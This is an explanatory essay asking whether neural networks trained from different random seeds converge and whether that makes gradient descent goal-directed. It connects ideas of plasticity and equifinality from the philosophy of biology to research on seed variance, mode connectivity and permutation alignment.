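# Do separately trained neural networks converge, and does that make gradient descent goal-directed?

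## What plasticity means and how a neural network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the automatic procedure that adjusts them until the function does some task well. Training usually begins from random weights. Two networks trained from different random weights usually reach nearly the same score, and they often behave alike as well. Philosophers of biology have long been interested in this kind of pattern. When an animal or a machine ends up in the same place wherever it starts, several of them have taken this as a mark that it has a goal. This raises the question of whether gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, is goal-directed. The same question applies to natural selection, which also produces complicated working things and which biology students learn to regard as having no goal.

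### Plasticity and persistence

The vocabulary comes from an effort in the 1940s and 1950s to describe purposeful behaviour without assuming a mind behind it. Tugby's *Teleology* lists E. S. Russell, Gerd Sommerhoff and Richard Braithwaite among the people who developed it, followed by the philosopher Ernest Nagel in 1961 and 1979. A person, a bacterium and a thermostat all seem to aim at something, but only the person clearly has intentions, so these writers studied the pattern of the behaviour and set aside its inner source, at least at first.

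Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, explain the two central terms with the example of a homing torpedo, which steers by the sound of its target ship. **Plasticity** is the capacity of a process to reach the same outcome from many different starting points. A crew can launch the torpedo from south or west of the ship, and it finds a path to the ship either way. **Persistence** is the tendency of a process to return to its course after a disturbance. If the noise of a passing pod of whales draws the torpedo off course, it turns back toward the ship once the whales have gone.

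The definitions vary slightly between writers. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* paraphrases Nagel as saying that a system's behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal state by alternative paths or from different initial positions. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to internal or external events that threaten to keep it from that state. Sommerhoff, in 1950, required flexibility, meaning that the system has to modify its behaviour with respect to its target, which seems to cover both of Nagel's terms. Braithwaite used "different starting positions" to mean different circumstances, not only different locations.

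The outcome can also be a quantity rather than a place. Nagel's illustration was the water content of human blood, which Okasha (2022) calls a textbook example in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When someone drinks or sweats a lot, both rates change, and the water content returns to about 90%. The starting points here are too much water and too little.

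Nagel and Braithwaite both accepted that plasticity and persistence come in degrees, and that a system has more of them the wider the range of starting points and disturbances it can cope with. Lee and McShea noted that reaching a goal from various starting points is not enough to show plasticity, because something wandering at random on a line or a flat surface with no barriers will also get there eventually. They instead measured plasticity by how much longer the path becomes as the starting distance grows, compared with a straight path to the goal. They measured persistence by how much more often the thing moves toward the goal than it would by chance. They tried both measures on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person following a heat gradient. They declined to set a threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed. I think that was wise, since even a marble rolling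 to the bottom of a bowl is plastic and persistent, and few people would say it has a goal.

### Equifinality, and two words with double meanings

Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the biologist who founded general systems theory, described nearly the same pattern, which he called **equifinality**. It means reaching the same end state from different initial conditions and by different routes. In *General System Theory* (1968), he contrasted it with the behavior of closed systems, which exchange nothing with their surroundings. For example, the final concentrations of chemicals in a sealed vessel depend on the amounts that went in. An open system, such as a living body with food and heat passing through it, can reach the same final state from many starting points.

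Von Bertalanffy's main example was an experiment by the embryologist Hans Driesch. A normal sea urchin can develop from a whole egg, from either half of a divided egg, or from two whole eggs fused together. Driesch thought that no physical process could do this, and he concluded that some soul-like factor must foresee the finished animal and steer the embryo toward it. Von Bertalanffy answered that any open system that reaches a steady state has to show equifinality, so the embryo breaks no physical law and nothing needs to foresee the result. Equifinality means only that different routes lead to the same end, without implying a goal, whereas Nagel offered plasticity as part of what it means to be goal-directed.

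Von Bertalanffy also thought equifinality distinguished organisms from physical devices. According to *Equifinality*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web's online cybernetics dictionary, computer models of such behaviour have since made that distinction less clear.

Modellers use "equifinality" differently. The hydrologist Keith Beven made the term common in the 1990s among people who simulate rivers and rainfall. He used it to mean that many different parameter settings fit the measured data equally well, so modellers cannot tell from the data which setting is right. This sense describes only the settings, not a process that reaches them from different starting points. A model could have a million equally good settings and a fitting procedure that never finds any of them, or one that always finds the same one. Neural networks have a great many equally good settings, so equifinality in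 Beven's sense is nearly always present, but this does not by itself show that training is equifinal in von Bertalanffy's sense.

"Plasticity" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it usually means a network's ability to keep learning new tasks, and researchers call the decline of that ability "loss of plasticity". Here the word always has the philosophers' meaning.

### Weights, loss, gradient descent and seeds

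A network takes its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, usually applies a fixed rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and sends on the answer, called its activation. The layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. The pattern of activations that an input produces in them is the network's **representation** of that input.

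The **loss** is a number measuring the network's error on its training task. For a network that labels photographs, it is high when the network gives the correct labels low probability. Training reduces the loss by **gradient descent**. For every weight, the computer calculates how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Then it moves all the weights a little, each in proportion to its effect, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. In practice, it estimates each step from a small random batch of the data, because using all the data each time would be too slow. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

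A random-number generator makes the random choices, starting from a single number called the **seed**. The seed usually fixes the initial weights and the order in which the training data arrive, so a new seed gives a new starting point. Repeating a run with the same seed, software and hardware should produce the same network or one very close to it.

The terms used for the torpedo apply fairly directly to neural networks. A network with a million weights is a point in a million-dimensional space, and a training run is a path through that space. Lee and McShea say that their measures work in any such abstract space, and they give the temperature of a house with a thermostat as an example. The initial weights correspond to the launch site. The order of the data acts partly like the whales, since each random batch pushes the path slightly off the line that the full data would give. Changing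 the seed normally changes both the initial weights and the data order, so an experiment that compares seeds tests a mixture of plasticity and persistence unless the experimenter varies only one.

### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has one input *x*, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies *x* by a weight *u*, and the output multiplies the result by a weight *v*, so the network calculates

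f(x) = u·v·x

The task is to output *x* itself, which the network does perfectly when *uv* = 1. A natural loss is (*uv* − 1)². Its slope is 2(*uv* − 1)*v* with respect to the weight *u* and 2(*uv* − 1)*u* with respect to the weight *v*.

If a run starts at (*u*, *v*) = (2, 0.1), the product *uv* is 0.2, so the loss is 0.64. The slopes are −0.16 for *u* and −3.2 for *v*. Both are negative, so both weights should grow, and *v* should grow twenty times as fast. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become (2.0016, 0.132) and the loss falls to about 0.54. If the steps are very small and the run continues until the loss is nearly zero, the weights end near (2.06, 0.49).

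Another run starts at (1, 0.5), with a loss of 0.25 and slopes of −0.5 and −1. Its weights grow at more similar rates, and it ends near (1.20, 0.83).

| | Run from (2, 0.1) | Run from (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Loss at the end | 0 | 0 |
| Output for x = 3, at the end | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden activation u·x for x = 3, at the end | 6.17 | 3.60 |
| Weights at the end | (2.06, 0.49) | (1.20, 0.83) |

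The two finished networks give the same answer to every possible input but compute different intermediate numbers. They end up different because the starting weights determine a quantity that training with tiny steps cannot change.

The network also shows a kind of persistence. If *v* is lowered to 0.30 after the run has finished at (2.06, 0.49), the loss jumps to about 0.15. When training resumes, the loss returns to zero, but the weights settle near (2.09, 0.48), slightly away from their earlier values. Training fails from some starting points. At exactly (0, 0), both slopes are zero, so the weights don't move and the loss stays at 1. With very small steps, a run from (1, −1) also ends up at (0, 0). Almost any other starting point works.

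### Four levels of convergence

Did the two runs converge? That depends on what one compares. There are four **levels of convergence** to choose from, meaning four things that two runs might share:

- **Loss.** Both networks make the same amount of error.
- **Function.** Both give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- **Representation.** Both produce the same internal activations for the same inputs.
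- **Weights.** Both have the same numbers in the same places.

If two networks of the same design have the same weights, they also agree on everything above weights in the list. Agreement on an item higher in the list doesn't guarantee agreement on the items below it. For example, two networks that label photographs might each get 50 out of 1,000 wrong with no mistakes in common, so they have the same score but compute different functions. The two-weight runs have the same loss and function but different weights.

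Representations are awkward to compare, even in this tiny case. The hidden activations differ, 6.17 against 3.60, but by the same factor of about 1.7 for every input. Under comparisons that ignore overall scale, as some standard ones do, the two representations are identical. Whether two real networks "have the same representation" will always depend partly on which differences the researcher chooses to ignore.

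The two-weight network's final loss meets von Bertalanffy's standard because, as with the sea urchin, it is the same from nearly every start. Its final weights don't, because they depend on the initial ones, like the concentrations in the sealed vessel.

### The question

If training from many seeds ends in the same place, is gradient descent goal-directed in Sommerhoff and Nagel's sense, and does natural selection lack that property? Okasha gives the usual view of selection, that anyone who accepts Darwinism must give up the idea that evolution itself is heading for a goal, although the organisms it produces do behave in goal-directed ways. Some biologists now dispute the claim that evolution itself has no goal.

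In both cases, whether two outcomes count as "the same place" depends on the level at which they are compared. Bats and birds both fly, but a bat's wing is skin stretched between long fingers, while a bird's wing has feathers along the arm. Evolution arrived at the same outcome twice in what the wings do, but not in how they are built.

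## Training the same network many times: similar scores, different answers

The most direct way to find out whether training is plastic is to repeat it with a new seed and compare the results. Researchers often do this three times to put an error bar on a result. A few groups have done it fifty, a hundred or 5,000 times to study the differences between runs. Separate runs usually match closely in loss, or in the test scores used as a proxy for it, but much less closely in function, meaning the answers the trained networks give to particular questions.

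### Fifty language models

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied language models of five sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Each size already had one finished run, and they added nine more with new seeds, for fifty runs in all. Every run took 143,000 training steps through a collection of English documents about 300 billion tokens long. The seed determined the initial weights and how the software shuffled the documents before packing them into training sequences, so no two seeds produced quite the same sequences.

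The researchers tested the models on eight sets of questions, including school science exams and puzzles about everyday physics. Accuracy was much the same across the ten runs of each size. On the four tests where every size beat guessing, only two of the fifty runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model. In both, the loss spiked suddenly during training, and both finished with worse scores than the other runs of that size. So persistence mostly held, but these two runs had not recovered by the end of training.

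This rule finds stragglers well, but it compares each run with the spread of its own group, so it doesn't show how wide that spread is in percentage points. On the four harder tests, all the models did about as well as guessing, so their similar scores there don't mean much.

### Equal scores and unequal answers

Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 yes/no questions correctly. If they make the same 20 mistakes, they agree on all 100 questions. If they share no mistakes, each is wrong on 20 questions that the other gets right, so they agree on only 60. Each shared mistake adds two questions to their agreement, so they can agree on any even number from 60 to 100.

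Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and **Cohen's kappa** (κ) corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would match if each gave its usual mix of answers without regard to the question. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If both models say "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the example works out like this:

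| Mistakes in common (out of 20 each) | Questions answered alike | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 4 (the average if mistakes are independent) | 68 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 100 | 1.00 |

Van der Wal and colleagues calculated κ between each run and the seed 0 run of the same size. It peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end. A κ of 0.5 would mean matching answers on about 75% of yes/no questions, or about 62–63% of questions with four equally popular options. So models of the same size and nearly the same accuracy disagreed on roughly a quarter to a little over a third of the questions.

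The early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge, because at step 1,000 the models had only just begun to do better than guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that they were all picking the same wrong default answer. Each run's agreement with its own final version kept rising until the end of training, so each run was settling on a fixed set of answers that differed from the other runs' sets.

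### Growing less alike while improving

Kappa only registers which option a model picks. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same family of models but compared the whole list of probabilities that each one gives to the possible next tokens. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two models with probabilities *p* and *q* is

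KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) )

where the sum runs over every possible next token *s*. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If one model gives 90% to "blue" and 10% to "red" while the other gives 50% to each, it is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. They preferred KL to correlation because correlation can mislead. Two untrained networks both spread their probability almost evenly over all tokens, so they are nearly identical, but the tiny leftover differences are random and the correlation between them is close to zero.

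They averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and over many places in the text, and followed it through training. It went through four phases:

| Training steps | Runs compared with each other | What the models output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 16 | Hardly change | Nearly equal probability for every token |
| 16 to 256 | Quickly become more alike | Overall token frequencies, ignoring the context |
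| 256 to 2,000 | Quickly become less alike | Predictions that begin to use the context |
| After 2,000 | Slowly become more alike, if the model is large enough | Predictions that make more use of earlier text |

The third phase is surprising because the models' loss fell steadily the whole time, so each run was getting closer to the true statistics of the text even as the runs moved further from each other.

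An invented example shows how two runs can have similar scores but give different answers. The right next word is "blue" in one context and "red" in another, and both runs start by giving each word a 50% probability in each context. Run A learns the "blue" context first, giving the right word 90%, while run B learns the "red" context first. Later, each run learns the other context too.

| | Loss of run A | Loss of run B | Average KL between them |
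|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Each has learned one context | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Each has learned both | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

The two runs have the same loss at every stage, and it falls from each stage to the next. They agree perfectly at the start only because neither has learned anything yet.

In the real models the last stage was incomplete. The larger models came back together faster than the smaller ones, and the smallest mostly stayed as far apart as they had become. By the end they were about as far apart as when they began, so Fehlauer and colleagues concluded that these models do not converge to a shared solution.

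Separate runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on grammatical words like "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended up less alike than they had been before training. This may be because the data determine what a network learns about common cases, while what it learns about rare ones depends on the details of each run, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

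Fehlauer and colleagues used a small sample of five of the ten seeds and 4,662 tokens of mostly English text. One of the five was seed 3, which van der Wal and colleagues had flagged as one of two outliers at the largest size. The early phases also occur while training is gradually raising its step size from near zero, which may shape some of the pattern. The same broad pattern did appear on a grammar test. Apart from the first two phases, it also appeared in a set of models of a different design, which had no checkpoints available from the early steps.

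### Matching on the standard test and diverging on a harder one

The earlier evidence came mostly from BERT, a Google language model that researchers adapted to particular tasks by **fine-tuning**, a shorter round of training that starts from a general model's finished weights. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs began from the same BERT weights, and the seed changed only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small output layer on top.

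On the standard test for this task, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all 100 were wrong on 526, some of which seem to be mislabeled.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut. A model can do well on the standard test by answering "implies" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first, but this fails on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Apparently some models had learned something about word order and others had learned to count shared words, and the standard test didn't detect the difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of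 Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a 2022 result by Juneja and colleagues that dividing the 100 models by whether low-loss paths connect them gives almost the same two groups.

McCoy and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, both from 2018, with similar results. In one, 50 networks all scored above 99% on data like their training data, but their scores on one set of unusual examples ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. In the other, most of 5,000 small networks failed to combine the rules they had learned, but a few succeeded. Those experiments used artificial tasks deliberately made ambiguous, whereas McCoy and colleagues found the same effect with ordinary sentences. They attributed it to the loss having many equally good low points and networks having too few built-in biases for training to reach the same one consistently.

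D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure **underspecified** if it can return many different networks that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. This is close to Beven's sense of equifinality. D'Amour and colleagues also showed that these networks can behave very differently on other kinds of data.

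Researchers trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, from 50 seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. Two of these networks gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary photographs. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have differed on at least 36%, so they shared far more mistakes than chance would produce. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, they differed on 51%.

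D'Amour and colleagues also varied the earlier stage of training that McCoy and colleagues had held fixed. They trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy twenty times. On a test of judging how similar two sentences are, the models' results ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. But their similarity scores followed gender stereotypes about jobs to very different degrees, with correlations to the real share of women in each job ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. The random seeds for both the original training and the fine-tuning contributed to the variation.

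### Larger models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

BERT and the PolyPythias models are small by 2026 standards. Training larger models repeatedly is expensive, so the evidence for them comes mostly from sets of three runs, usually done to check some other result.

In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 7 billion weights from scratch. They used three seeds for only two of their setups, both at 3 billion weights, and ran each of the others once.

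Fine-tuning takes less compute than training from scratch, so some sets of runs are much larger. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of the base and large versions of BERT on one small task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. With an unlimited supply of test questions, the estimated standard deviation would be 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The smaller model's runs were therefore about equally good, and most of the spread in their scores came from getting different questions wrong. The larger model's runs differed in quality, although one might expect the opposite from Fehlauer and colleagues' results, in which larger models' runs were more alike. The large BERT is known for unstable fine-tuning, so size may not be the cause.

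Two reports show how easily seed differences can be mistaken for the effects of more data or a different method. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a 7-billion-weight model seemed to improve steadily as the amount of fine-tuning data grew, but the improvement disappeared when the team repeated the experiment with three new seeds. The new runs did agree on which questions were hard. When two runs were compared, both got wrong about 60% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong, so two runs with 40 mistakes each would share about 30. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a team repeated its fine-tuning, changing only the seed. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the error bar that people usually quote, which leaves out differences between runs. The team concluded that it had been reporting differences between methods that were too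 small for its tests to detect.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make highly scored answers more likely, and people now commonly use it after ordinary training. Its results repeat fairly well from seed to seed in total score:

- In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which covers models that write code, the standard deviation across three seeds was under 0.5 points at 32 billion weights and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. The mix of failures was stable too, with similar shares of wrong programs and of programs that used too much time or memory.
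- In *DAGent* (2026), three seeds of an 8-billion-weight model had standard deviations below 1.6 points, and no seed reversed the ranking of the two methods that the team was comparing.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports results for a 7-billion-weight model on competition mathematics. Three runs of a standard reinforcement-learning method, each with a different seed, solved 7.6%, 8.4% and 8.7% of the problems in one try. With 256 tries per problem, the same runs solved 47.8%, 43.3% and 44.4%. The run that was worst at one try was best at 256, so a model's usual answer and the range of answers it can produce don't necessarily improve together when the seed changes. Three runs are too few to say how common this is.

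### How different were the starting points?

Plasticity is a matter of degree, and most of the experiments above tested it over a narrow range of starting points. McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs all started with the same weights except in the output layer. The reinforcement-learning runs also typically start from an already trained model. In *WinDOM* (2026), three such runs for a model that finds things on a computer screen started from the same saved model, and their accuracy differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

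Training from scratch with different seeds changes nearly every starting weight but hardly changes what the networks do at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues found that all their models began by giving nearly equal probability to every token, and point out that the standard rules for choosing initial weights enforce this. The fifty PolyPythias runs therefore started with nearly the same function despite their very different weights, and running more seeds doesn't widen this range of starting functions.

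Deliberately changing a network's starting point can have a lasting effect. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave some models a 500-step warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, before the normal training on text. In nine of twelve comparisons, the warmed-up models scored at least 0.6 points higher, and the average gain in those nine was 1.6 points. At 3 billion weights, the advantage remained after 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. The same warm-up on ordinary text made almost no difference. Most of these comparisons used a single run each, so some of the smaller gains could be differences between seeds. *WinDOM* reports a starker effect, where reinforcement learning did worse from a later checkpoint of the previous training stage than from an early one, and extra steps didn't fix this.

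In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) tried to make the starting weights as unhelpful as possible. They copied the training images with some pixels blanked out, gave each copy a random label, and trained a network from random weights until it had memorised these labels. They then trained this network normally on the correct labels and compared the results with training from the usual random start, running each setup five times.

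With plain SGD, networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images from both kinds of start. On new images, a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, got 84.8% from the usual random start and 56.0% from the bad one. On some other datasets the gap reached 40 points. Plain SGD moved a relative distance of only about 0.2 from the bad start, compared with about 0.95 from a random one. It made small changes until the network fitted the training labels, and most of the damage from the bad start remained.

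They then added three common features of modern training. Data augmentation randomly crops and flips the images. An *l*₂ penalty adds a charge for large weights to the loss. Momentum makes each step continue partly in the direction of the previous ones. Accuracy on new images for the same network was as follows:

| Added to plain SGD | From a random start | From the bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
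| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| *l*₂ penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With all three additions, the bad start made no difference to the score. This is the best evidence here for plasticity over a wide range of starting points, but it depends on the additions. Plain gradient descent reached zero training error from both kinds of start, but what it learned depended on the start, so it was plastic only in its training error. Two of the three additions change the loss that training reduces, either by adding a term or by calculating it on altered images. The solution near the bad start where plain SGD stops has a low loss under plain training, but its loss can be much higher with these additions. Liu and colleagues compared scores, not individual answers, so it remains open whether the networks that recovered from the bad start make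 the same mistakes as the others.

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the routes runs take show the same dependence on the training recipe. They trained 40 seeds on each of several tasks and used a statistical model to divide training into a few stages, based on summary statistics of the weights. All 40 runs of an image classifier passed through the same stages in the same order. Small networks learning to add numbers on a 113-hour clock took several different routes to a low loss, some of them thousands of passes through the data longer than others. This is equifinality in von Bertalanffy's sense. But when Hu and colleagues removed two standard stabilising parts from the image classifier, its runs also began to vary, and small changes to the clock-arithmetic setup made its runs much less sensitive to the seed. How much the seed mattered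 therefore depended on the network design and training settings, not on gradient descent or the task alone.

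## Low-loss paths between separately trained networks

Two training runs that reach nearly the same loss with different weights may have ended in separate valleys of the loss or at different points in the same valley. Comparing their final losses can't distinguish these cases, so researchers measure the loss of networks whose weights lie on a path between the two. If the loss stays low along the whole path, the runs ended in one connected region of good solutions.

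### Barriers in the two-weight network

The simplest path between two networks is a straight line. If A and B are the lists of their weights, every point on the line has the form λA + (1 − λ)B, with λ between 0 and 1, and λ = 1/2 gives the plain average. The **loss barrier** is the largest rise in loss along the line, compared with the same mixture of the losses at the two ends:

barrier(A, B) = max over λ of [ L(λA + (1 − λ)B) − λL(A) − (1 − λ)L(B) ]

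Two networks are linearly mode connected if this barrier is close to zero, where a "mode" is a low point in the loss that training has found. Plain **mode connectivity** only requires that some path, possibly curved, keeps the loss low.

The two-weight network, whose loss is (*uv* − 1)², has barriers of both kinds. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give zero loss, and both networks output *x*. The straight line between them passes through (0, 0), where the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. Every curve between them also reaches a loss of 1, because each weight has to pass through zero to change sign, and the loss is 1 whenever either weight is zero. But the two networks are copies of each other. Flipping the signs of both weights leaves the network's function unchanged and moves (−1, −1) onto (1, 1), so the barrier disappears.

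The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are all positive, but there is still a loss barrier on the straight line between the two points. At the midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), *uv* is about 1.56 and the loss is about 0.32. The curve *uv* = 1 joins the two points at zero loss, and the loss stays below 0.016 even on a path of two straight pieces that meet at (1, 1). The same curve joins (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), but the loss at the midpoint of the straight line between them is about 600. The two training runs in the first section's table ended much closer together, and the barrier between them is only about 0.006.

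Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, counted the separate pieces of the zero-loss set for networks that only multiply by square weight matrices. With *l* layers, the set has 2^(*l*−1) pieces regardless of layer width, so the two-weight network has two. In a network with three weights, letting the input skip past some layers reduced the number from four to three. If the hidden layers have at least two units, reordering the units is enough to bring any two solutions into the same piece. They also derived cases where the straight-line barrier has no upper limit, as in the example with 10 and 0.1.

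### Curved paths between image classifiers

In real networks, the straight line between two separately trained sets of weights usually passes through high loss. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. Halfway between two trained networks of an older design, VGG-16, the error on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, the same as guessing at random among ten labels. For two newer designs, the error along the line peaked at 80% and 66%.

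They then looked for a path with a single bend. They kept the two trained networks fixed and started the bend midway between them. At each step, they picked a random point on the path, calculated the gradient of the loss there, and moved the bend to lower that loss. Training loss and test error barely changed along the resulting path of two straight pieces. Such paths aren't unique. Two searches between the same pair of networks, which were 50 units apart, put their bends 29.6 units apart.

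Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found the same thing independently with a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of networks along the straight line between two trained networks, moved each one at right angles to the chain to reduce its loss, and added more wherever the loss between neighbours was still high. For each design they joined ten separately trained networks. The table gives averages for some of these designs. CIFAR-100 is a version of the dataset with 100 labels.

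| Network and dataset | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

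These rises are small compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, but they aren't always small compared with the loss at the ends of the path. On CIFAR-100, the highest training loss on the ResNet-56 path was seven times the loss at the ends, and an ordinary training run gets below that level about halfway through. These figures are upper limits, since a better search might find a lower path. Draxler and colleagues concluded that the good solutions are best seen as points on one connected surface of low loss.

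They also explained why spare units help. A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of *x*. One unit passes on positive inputs, the other passes on negative inputs with the sign removed, and the output adds the two. Swapping the units along with their connections changes the network's weights but not its function, a property called **permutation symmetry**. Averaging the weights of the two versions cancels the incoming weights, so the output is always zero.

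A third, idle unit lets the two units swap places without changing the output. Its outgoing weight is zero, so its incoming weight can change freely until it matches the second unit's. The outgoing weight can then shift gradually from the second unit to the third. The second unit is now idle, so it can replace the first unit in the same way, and then the first can replace the third.

But the networks on these paths differ by more than swapped units. Draxler and colleagues found that for their deeper designs, the sets of test images that two networks got wrong overlapped by at most 70%. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one end network and a network partway along the path. Once the second network was about 40% of the way along, this average did as well as the average of the two end networks. Averaging two networks that always gave the same answers would bring no improvement,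 so the networks along the path must differ in function.

### When runs share their early training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) returned to straight lines to test when in training the region where a run will end up becomes fixed. They trained an image classifier for a certain number of steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different data orders and different random changes to the images. They then measured how much the error rose along the straight line between the two trained copies, and counted a rise of under 2 percentage points as no barrier.

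When the copies were made at the start of training, and so shared only their initial weights, error on the line between the trained networks rose to the level of guessing, except in a small network for reading handwritten digits. Copies made later were linearly connected. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 reached this point after 2,000 of its 63,000 training steps, about 3%, and VGG-16 after 1.5%. The larger ImageNet classifiers took longer, 20% of training for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3.

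Copies made late have less training left to drift apart, and this alone might explain the result. Frankle and colleagues tested this by giving the copies a full-length training run from the point of copying. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the barriers were the same as before.

This experiment varies only the disturbances, so it is closer to a test of persistence than comparing seeds is. Early in training, a different data order is enough to produce final networks separated by a high loss barrier. After the first few percent of training (or the first fifth, for the larger networks), a different order still changes the final weights, but the networks end up in the same linearly connected region.

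### Reordering the units

Networks with different starting weights share no early training, and the straight line between them normally crosses a high loss barrier. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues suggested that most of this barrier comes from the arbitrary order of the units. Random initial weights determine which unit learns which feature, so two runs could learn the same features but store them in a different order. Entezari's group conjectured that, for wide enough networks, most solutions SGD finds would have no barrier between them once the units were suitably reordered.

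Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) estimate in *Git Re-Basin* that the units of ResNet-50 can be ordered in about 10^55,109 ways, but they found workable reorderings, usually within minutes. Their weight-matching method reorders the units of one network so that its weights lie as close as possible to those of the other. No fast method can be expected to solve this exactly for deep networks, so theirs finds the best order for one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this across the layers until nothing improves. Ordering a single layer is a standard problem, like assigning workers to jobs. A second method pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs. A third uses training to search for the order with the lowest loss midway between the two networks' weights. It gave the lowest barriers but needed far more computing.

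With these methods, Ainsworth and colleagues reported the first zero-barrier line between separately trained ResNets, on CIFAR-10. The result has several limits:

- It needed very wide networks. According to Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its usual width and VGG-16 four times.
- On ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier but didn't remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that wider networks would do better.
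- They constructed a pair of good solutions by hand that no reordering can join with a low-loss line. Since SGD doesn't normally find such solutions, they concluded that linear connectivity comes from the training procedure and not from the network design alone.

Averaging itself causes some of the remaining barrier. *REPAIR* (2022) shows that the units of averaged networks vary less and less from input to input in deeper layers, until some are almost constant. It rescales the activations so that they vary as much as in the original networks.

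The evidence also supports a weaker claim than the one people often quote. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish two versions. In the weak version, the neurons of two trained networks, B and C, can each be reordered to remove the barrier to a third network, A, but there may still be a barrier between B and C that takes a different reordering to remove. In the strong version, each network has a single ordering, and together these orderings remove the barriers between all the networks at once. Only the strong version would put all the solutions in one bowl-shaped region, and Sharma and colleagues argue that earlier experiments support only the weak one.

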